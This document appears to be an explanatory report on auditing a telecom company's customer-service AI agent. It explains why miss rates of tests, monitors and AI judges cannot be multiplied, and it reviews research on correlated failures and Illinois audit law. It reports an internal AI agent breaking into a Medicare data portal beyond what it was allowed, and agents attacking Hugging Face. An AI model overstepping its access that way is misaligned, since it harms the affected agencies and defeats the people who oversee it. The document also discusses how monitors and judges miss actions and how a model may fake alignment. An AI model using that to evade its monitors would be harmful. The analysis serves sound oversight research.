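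Customers, banks and the regulator may notice violations that the telecom company's monitor and auditors overlook, though they will notice some more readily than others. A customer can see that her bill is wrong, but if the agent failed to tell her about a 24-month commitment, she may find out only when she tries to leave.

### A breach that nobody outside noticed

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

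| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. | 84 |
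| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable. | 88 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. Unlike the Austin school district, the agency apparently had no record that prompted anyone to investigate.

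OpenAI discovered the breach because it reviewed old runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help examine about 50 petabytes of data, and had told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

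A random sample would have been nearly useless for finding these incidents. If 1,000 of a billion runs contained a break-in, a sample of 2,000 runs would have a 0.2% chance of including one. When violations are rare and serious, a company that wants to find the victims has to search all its records. It can do so only if it kept sufficiently detailed records before it knew what to look for.

However, a search on this scale doesn't by itself give a violation rate. OpenAI would also have to measure what share of incidents its reviewing models miss, for example by planting some in the data. The telecom company would have the same problem if it used a language model to read all 1,000,000 of its runs. The model might find hundreds of violations that the monitor had missed, which would be very useful to the customers affected. But to bound the rate of remaining violations, auditors would still need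 to read a random sample of the runs that both the monitor and the model had passed. If they read 2,000 and found no violations, the bound would again be about 0.19%.

The Medicare case also shows that an audit does little to limit harm if the company is slow to act on it. OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the breach before it told the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. If the telecom company's auditors find that the agent has disclosed a customer's data, the telecom company may have only 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the regulator. Before the audit begins, it should choose who will decide whether to notify.

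### What Illinois requires of outside auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Its law, SB 315, requires them to hire an outside auditor every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the law with the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act and describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work.

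The audit requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with these and related duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

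The Act sensibly protects the auditor's independence by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and barring the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, which could make it hard to review a large sample of runs.

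The auditor does not have to check whether each action of an AI agent was legal. The Act concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident can arise, among other ways, from conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This criterion resembles the British definition of a traffic infraction by a self-driving vehicle, but it covers only very large harms, so a developer could pass the audit even if its agent had misled thousands of customers about their contracts.

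The Act's separate duty to report incidents has similar limits. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on the published facts, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The telecom company only deploys an agent, so the Act would not apply to it even in Illinois. If the developer of its underlying model is covered, the company could cite the developer's audit report as evidence that the developer follows its own procedures. The report would not support any figure for violations of Irish consumer law. To support such a figure, the company has to commission its own audit, and it could borrow the Illinois rules on payment and conflicts of interest. It should also let the auditors draw the random sample directly from the log, so that nobody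 who works on the agent can influence which runs they read.

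## Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

The telecom company can now put a miss rate on each of its three layers, and it will be tempted to multiply them. The result is the multiplicative estimate:

```
joint miss rate ≈ p1 × p2 × p3 × ...
```

Multiplying miss rates gives the right estimate if the checks fail independently, so that a violation missed by one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next, but usually it is more likely. In the staged trial from the first section, the monitor missed 10% of violations and the auditors missed 20%. Multiplying these rates gave 2%, but the two checks together missed 6%, because the auditors missed 6 of the 10 violations that got past the monitor and only 14 of the 90 that it caught.

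### The exact formula for two checks

For two checks with miss rates p1 and p2, the joint miss rate is exactly:

```
joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))
```

The first term is the multiplicative estimate, and the second corrects it. φ (phi) is the correlation between the first check missing a violation and the second check missing it. If φ is zero, the checks fail independently. If it is positive, they tend to miss the same violations, and if it is negative, they tend to miss different ones.

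In the staged trial, the square root is 0.12 and the joint miss rate exceeds the estimate by 0.04, so φ is about 0.33. This correlation triples the joint miss rate, even though it sounds weak.

The value of φ can also be hard to interpret, because it reaches 1 only if both checks miss exactly the same violations. That is impossible if the monitor misses 10% of violations and the auditors miss 20%. In that case φ can be at most 0.67, when the auditors miss everything the monitor misses.

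Correlation matters more as the checks improve. The table shows two equally good checks with a φ of only 0.1.

| Miss rate of each check | Multiplicative estimate | Joint miss rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 |

With three checks, the company cannot work out how many violations escape all of them, even if it knows φ for every pair. It can still multiply the miss rates if it measures each one only on violations that the earlier checks missed, as in the audit risk model.

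### An example with two kinds of violation

Suppose the agent would commit 10,000 violations a year if the company had no checks. Of these, 9,000 are violations under the company's own reading of the law. A court would recognise the other 1,000 as violations, but the company's lawyers do not. For instance, the agent offers a cheaper tariff to a departing customer who has objected to marketing, and the lawyers have decided that such an offer isn't marketing.

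Testing catches a violation if it reveals the cause and the engineers fix that cause before release. For simplicity, we assume the auditors read every run, which favors the audit. The figures are illustrative.

| Kind of violation | Number | Tests miss | Monitor misses | Audit misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the company's reading | 9,000 | 5% | 5% | 10% | About 2 |
| Outside it | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
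| Both kinds | 10,000 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 19% | About 1,002 |

Each layer's overall miss rate is a weighted average. For the tests, it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%. Multiplying the three overall rates gives 0.4%, so the company would expect about 40 violations to get past all three layers, but the true number is 25 times as high.

Within the first kind, the layers fail independently, and multiplication works: 9,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 is 2.25. All the correlation comes from mixing the two kinds. For the tests and the monitor, it is:

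```
joint miss rate = 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.10225
φ = (0.10225 − 0.145²) / (0.145 × 0.855) ≈ 0.66
```

Only the tests and the monitor can prevent violations, so their joint miss rate determines the remaining risk of violations. About 1,020 violations a year take effect, whereas multiplying the two miss rates predicts 210. If each violation occurs in a separate run, the company is slightly above its limit of 1,000 such runs but believes it is far below it.

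The 1,000 customers still have a legal grievance, even though the company could correctly reply that its lawfulness claim, as worded, covers only breaches under its lawyers' reading, and that about 22 of those take effect.

Suppose the company now spends heavily on better tests, a better monitor and more careful auditors, all working from the same legal reading.

| Miss rates on the first kind | Multiplicative estimate | True number | φ for tests and monitor |
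|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 1,002 | 0.66 |
| Halved in every layer | 22 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Zero in every layer | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

The estimate falls by three-quarters, while only two fewer violations escape. The layers' misses also become more correlated as the layers improve, because a growing share of the violations they still miss are ones that no layer can catch. If every layer misses the same 10% of violations, the joint miss rate can't fall below 10%, however many such layers the company adds.

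A trial with planted violations probably wouldn't reveal this, because the engineers would plant only the first kind. The layers do fail independently on those, so the company would measure a φ near zero and report it in good faith. Experiments have a further limit when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software has to meet, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to make it an axiom.

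### Why separately built checks fail together

The case of two unequal kinds of violation is a special case of a result from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams wrote the same program separately and the computer ran all the versions and followed the majority. They expected teams that never spoke to each other to make unrelated mistakes.

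Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work isn't enough. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. This share measures how difficult the input is. If we pick two programmers at random, the probability that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)², since neither programmer influences the other. Averaging over all the inputs gives:

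```
P(one program fails)   = mean of θ
P(both programs fail)  = mean of θ²
                       = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ
```

Since the variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, separately written programs fail together at least as often, on average, as multiplication predicts. They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

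Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails in 26% of tosses, not the 25% that multiplying the overall rates would give, although neither coin affects the other.

The same algebra applies to checks and violations, with θ as the probability that a check of a given type misses a particular violation. In the telecom example, θ is 0.05 for 90% of violations and 1 for the rest. The square of its mean (0.021) plus its variance (0.081) gives the joint miss rate of 10.2% for the tests and the monitor. About four-fifths of that rate comes from variation in how difficult the violations are to detect.

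Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of program versions needed. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. A designer who assumed independence would use five versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model seventeen are needed.

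A majority vote can become less reliable as voters are added. If 60% of programmers would write a version that gets a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Likewise, if the telecom company lets several AI judges vote on whether a statement is misleading, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict when most judges share the same misreading. Letting a single objection stop the message avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

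### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

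Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared every output with that of a program they had good reason to trust. Individually, the 27 were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their recorded rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

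The failures of some programs overlapped heavily. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine, which failed on 936, failed on all 323 of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. For this pair φ is about 0.59, the highest value possible with those two failure rates.

Some of the mistakes were easy to understand. To determine whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and testing tend to remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged through earlier use.

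The second explanation matters for a company that keeps repairing its checks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. As the telecom company adds each audit finding to its tests and its monitor, the remaining violations will increasingly be those that all its layers miss.

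The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracy.

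According to Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures, concentrated where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Their study has not yet been peer reviewed. Legal requirements can be ambiguous too, since a phrase such as "misleading omission" leaves a great deal to interpretation.

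### Choosing methods that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population of programmers, so that an input is equally difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If teams use deliberately different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

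```
P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB
```

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and unlike variance it can be negative. It is negative if the cases that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. Two such methods fail together less often than the product of their miss rates, so the product is too pessimistic an estimate.

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied both models to checks instead of programs. They admitted that negative covariance may be unlikely between separately written programs but thought it more plausible between different ways of finding faults. Their data came from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers had planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained students either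 to read the code or to test the program. The analysis used results from 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| One of each, multiplicative estimate | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, allowing for difficulty | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |

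For the second program, a checker and a tester together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers, and another escaped 81% of the checkers but 28% of the testers. For the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so a mixed pair misses slightly more faults than independence would imply, but still fewer than two people using the same method. Littlewood and colleagues proved that a mixed pair has this advantage over a same-method pair whenever applying one method twice is as effective as applying the other twice.

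Nobody in the experiment used both methods, so the researchers calculated the figures for pairs from the two separate groups, assuming that two people fail independently on any given fault. They chose only faults that either method could find, so the experiment included no faults like the telecom company's 1,000 violations, which all three layers are certain to miss.

For those violations, the company needs a check that doesn't use its lawyers' reading of the law. Suppose it replaces its auditors with outside lawyers who form their own view. They are less familiar with the company's products, so they miss 30% of the first kind of violation, three times as many as the old auditors. But they miss only half of the second kind. Their overall miss rate is 32%, compared with 19% for the old auditors, so the multiplicative estimate of violations that escape every layer rises from 40 to about 67.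 If the company chose its auditors by that estimate, it would keep the old ones, even though switching reduces the true number from about 1,002 to 507.

### What the three layers have in common

A shared blind spot is a class of violations that several layers miss for a common reason. Ghanem traces shared blind spots in software to training data, the origin of the models, suppliers, tools, methods of checking and the specification. A company's legal checks share some of these causes and have a few of their own.

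The most serious shared source of error is probably the legal reading that the test writers, the engineers who program the gate and the auditors all work from. If that reading wrongly exempts offers to departing customers, no test treats such an offer as a violation, the gate lets the offers through, and the auditors mark them as lawful. Every layer works as designed, but as Ghanem points out, checking a product against a specification can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong.

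Labels cause a narrower version of the same problem. The telecom company's gate relies on a classifier to distinguish marketing from billing support. If the company also uses this classifier to score its tests and to pick out marketing conversations for the auditors, a marketing offer mislabeled as billing support can escape the gate, the tests and the audit. Auditors can avoid this by sampling runs without regard to the labels and deciding the purpose of each message from its text.

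Checks also depend on what the company records. Suppose the agent can add an offer to a customer's next printed bill with a tool that creates no log entry. The monitor can't block the offer, and the auditors have no record of it. If the test software counts violations from the same log, it will miss the offer too.

Checks can also miss the same problems because they rely on related AI models. A company may use models from one family to run the agent, write test scenarios, judge live actions and read old conversations. Ghanem argues that a model tends to regard the flaws it typically produces as normal, so a related model is less likely to flag them. Buying the judge from another supplier may help less than expected, because suppliers train on much of the same public data. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that the models used to build, defend and test software all fail together, because nobody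 has measured all three roles at once. The evidence on pairs of models and on AI judges follows in "What has been measured about AI checks failing together".

The last common cause is the organisation's incentives. Suppose one manager is responsible for both contract renewals and the compliance budget. Test writers learn that scenarios about popular offers lead to arguments, engineers set the gate leniently so that it doesn't interrupt sales, and the auditors' brief concentrates on data protection. All three layers can then be weakest in the same place, even if nobody is dishonest.

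An outside auditor removes much of this pressure, which is why laws such as the one in Illinois regulate who pays the auditor and how. But an outside auditor who receives the company's legal reading, labels and log will miss many of the violations that the company misses. Ghanem makes a similar criticism of the engineering standard IEEE 1012, which defines independent verification by technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model.

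### Shared failures among AI safety methods

Researchers who try to make AI systems safe through training face the same question. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin with ten safety methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might make a method fail. Three of the methods are relatively cheap and fit into the way developers already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the better ones. The second replaces the human raters with an AI system that follows written principles, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

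- AI capabilities advance very suddenly or very far.
- The model pretends to share its developers' goals during training.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model behaves dangerously in situations unlike its training.

Adding the second method to the first therefore provides less protection than it seems. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and it withstands several conditions that defeat debate. Only the last of the five conditions clearly threatens both methods, but nobody has shown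 that they would work together in a leading model.

This analysis rests on argument rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. Their table shows whether a condition could make a method fail but not how often it would, so it can't be used to estimate φ. Two methods may be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they work so differently from training.

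The telecom company could draw up a similar table, with its layers as rows and the five common causes above as columns. If no layer would still work when the legal reading is wrong, the company knows that its next check should not depend on that reading, even though it can't say how many violations are involved.

### What correlated layers still add

Even if miss rates cannot simply be multiplied, several imperfect layers may still be better than one. Software engineers have reached much the same view. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report clear evidence that diverse versions increase reliability, but no agreement on how much. Ghanem cites further evidence from AI-written programs. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study,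 by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five versions achieved less than half the gain in reliability that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) argues for layered protection using an accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. An American bomber broke up in flight and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, but the fourth held. Because a single accident defeated three layers at once, multiplying their failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger. Leaving out the fourth mechanism would have been a worse mistake, since it was the only one left to prevent a detonation.

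The reply is also right about the telecom company. The company's monitor alone would let 1,450 of the 10,000 violations take effect. Testing before release reduces this to about 1,020, preventing roughly 430 violations even though φ is 0.66. The audit then finds only about 20 of the remaining violations. If the company had multiplied the miss rates, it would have expected the audit to find 81% of them.

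The company therefore has good reason to keep all three layers, but can't use the multiplicative estimate as evidence for its lawfulness claim unless it can show that the layers fail independently. The section "Bounds that hold without independence" covers weaker claims it can make without showing this. The useful figure for deciding which new check to pay for next is the share of violations missed by the existing layers that the new check catches. That share is about 2% for the old auditors and about 50% for the outside lawyers.

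## What has been measured about AI checks failing together

The telecom company's shared blind spot is invented, and only measurements can show how much the blind spots of real AI checks overlap. The study closest to the company's situation is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), by Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire. Yang gave 1,119 agent actions to a set of rules and to four AI judges, and compared which dangerous actions each missed.

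The actions were commands and tool calls, some harmless and others dangerous, such as deleting data or exposing a password. According to their labels, a check should block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. The rules were 174 text patterns that software compares with the proposed action. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Yang did not show them the human-written description of each action, because it often named the danger.

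| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |

Multiplying the miss rates predicts joint misses well for the rules and the judge, but for the two judges it predicts only about a fifth of the joint misses that occurred.

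In the table, an action counts as caught if the check passed it to a person for review. Yang also analysed the data with these escalations counted as misses, since a company may have nobody to deal with them. This changes GPT-5.5's miss rate the most, raising it from 1.4% to 9.8%. Yang's results below use the stricter count unless stated otherwise.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent checks, all with the same typical miss rate, that would together miss the same share of violations:

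```
equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)
g = geometric mean of the separate miss rates
  = √(p1 × p2) for two checks
```

Two checks that fail independently count as 2. The two judges in the table count as about 1.3, since ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3.

In the previous section's example with two kinds of violation, the telecom company's tests and monitor each missed 14.5% of violations, and 10.2% escaped both:

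```
ln(0.10225) / ln(0.145) ≈ 1.18
```

The company's two layers are therefore equivalent to 1.18 layers. Adding the auditors who use the company's interpretation of the law raises this to only 1.25, while adding the outside lawyers instead would raise it to 1.79.

The number can exceed 1 even when the checks overlap as much as possible. Suppose one check misses 10% of violations, another misses 40%, and the second misses everything the first misses. The joint miss rate is 10% and the geometric mean is 20%, so the two count as 1.43 layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value, or floor, beside each result.

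| Checks | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

If escalations count as catches, judge pairs range from 1.21 to 1.57 and rule–judge pairs from 1.80 to 2.13, so the two groups still don't overlap. The correlation φ shows the same split, with a median of 0.43 for judge pairs and 0.01 for rule–judge pairs.

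A high number of equivalent layers doesn't mean strong protection. Two independent checks that each miss half of all violations count as two equivalent layers but together miss a quarter of violations, whereas one good check might miss only 5%. The company also needs to know the joint miss rate.

### Different methods helped and different vendors hardly did

The three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 reduced this to 19, while adding the rules instead reduced it to 4. All four judges and the rules together missed 2.

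Using a second judge from another company made little difference. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 counted as 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. Yang doesn't attribute the difference to the vendor, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version. Yang later added a DeepSeek judge and logged the model version for every verdict. Pairing the DeepSeek judge with the other judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude judges.

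*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Having the same developer was associated with only two to seven percentage points more agreement, depending on the question set. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

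In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even when those models' accuracy is taken into account. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a more capable Llama model correct on only 67%. If the telecom company's agent misunderstands a tariff, a judge that misunderstands it in the same way will approve what the agent tells customers.

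Yang's results are encouraging for a company that combines a rule-based gate with an AI judge. But Yang's rules use no AI output, whereas the telecom company's marketing rule depends on a classifier that labels each message. If that classifier is a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the judge, and the gate and judge could then behave more like two judges.

### Panels of judges and majority votes

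Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether following the majority of many models corrects the errors they share, using nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The telecom company makes a similar judgment when it checks whether the agent's description of a tariff agrees with the contract.

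Kohli applied the same formula that survey statisticians use for groups of similar observations, with judges in place of test variants. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39:

```
effective judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2
```

Nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. If the average correlation stayed at 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member did better than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli's figure describes the value of a vote, and Yang's describes how often every check misses, so they aren't directly comparable.

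The closest evidence from law comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions across ten areas of law. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If models with these accuracies had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right on about 98%.

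For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but nobody could have told from the votes alone which model was right. How similarly two models answered depended more on ability than on vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the hardest questions depended on a recent ruling or on a document that the researchers had not supplied. An AI judge and an AI auditor that lack the same ruling would fail together. But the benchmark tests models' legal knowledge without access to sources, which is a different task from spotting a violation in a conversation.

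AI-written programs can share errors, which limits what a vote among them can correct. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Using different languages did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

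One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Two correct programs can outvote it, which explains much of the benefit that Ron and colleagues found in voting. Voting helps much less when two of the three programs share a fault. Most groups of three never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, slightly more than the average for a single program.

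Using different models helps in programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) tested twelve models' solutions to 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs from different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. A company that can afford only AI judges should therefore probably use different models rather than repeated answers from one, but it shouldn't expect much improvement.

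### When a better check adds nothing

Companies usually choose a check by its miss rate when tested alone. Yang found that this rate can be a poor guide to what the check adds to other checks. An extra package of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the package caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges, because nearly all the actions it newly caught were easy for the judges to catch too.

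A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns did slightly better, even though it missed 86% of the dangerous actions. When added to a group of three judges, it caught two or three actions that all three had missed, depending on which judges were in the group. The full rule layer caught between 17 and 28, so a check needs both a different method and reasonable accuracy on the cases in question.

The cloud package is a single example, and most of its new catches came from one collection of actions. It shows that a lower miss rate doesn't guarantee a better combination of checks, but not how often a lower miss rate fails to improve the combination.

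### Why the rules and judges may not be independent

Yang did not find enough evidence that the rules and judges miss actions independently. The planned test required a judge's odds of missing an action to differ by less than a factor of two between actions the rules missed and actions they caught. No rule–judge pair passed. With escalations counted as catches, so few actions escaped both checks that the data for one pair were compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3. On the same count, all four pairs passed a looser test, but so did two judges that clearly failed together, so Yang rejected that test.

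The rules also did better on familiar actions. Their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and had added rules after seeing failures on another. On these two collections the rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions, counting escalations as catches. On the third, which mainly covered cloud services and similar systems, they missed 52.9%. The telecom company's gate could likewise miss more dangerous actions when customers start asking about a product that its rules don't cover.

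Rules and judges overlapped more in what they missed on another research team's collection of risky commands for computer systems. The rules missed 77% of these commands, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Rule–judge pairs were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence, though pairs of judges still overlapped more than rule–judge pairs did.

Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for every check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also found that differences in difficulty between cases explained much of the joint failure of layered safeguards around language models. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between judges was due to difficulty, because the estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. If difficulty is the cause, adding another judge of the same kind will probably not help much, since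 it is likely to struggle with the same cases.

Miss rates also changed with the model version, though the contrast between rule–judge pairs and judge pairs persisted. With escalations counted as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. For another judge, the provider supplied a different version from the one Yang had requested in 50 of 112 batches, usually without notice. A company should therefore log the version behind every verdict and treat a measured miss rate as valid only for that version.

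Yang measured the checks when nobody was trying to evade them. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them, so the joint miss rates don't apply to a deliberate attack. The labels also reflect security risk, not whether an action breaches a legal duty, and no text pattern can detect every misleading omission in a contract renewal. The results give the telecom company a reason to combine different methods, but they don't provide a joint miss rate for any of its five duties.

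### Measuring joint failure for legal duties

No published study appears to have measured how often tests, monitors and auditors miss the same breaches of a legal duty. The comparison is harder than Yang's because the three layers examine different things. Testers examine the agent before release, the monitor examines the agent's actions, and auditors read completed runs.

One solution is to plant faults in the agent instead of violations in its records. Engineers could prepare copies of the telecom agent that each have one fault, such as mentioning a new commitment period only in a linked document. They would run the normal tests on each copy and record whether the tests reveal the fault. They would then run the copies in simulated conversations, with the monitor recording its verdicts but blocking nothing. The auditors would read the same conversations, mixed with lawful ones, without seeing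 the monitor's verdicts. The company would then know which layers had missed each fault.

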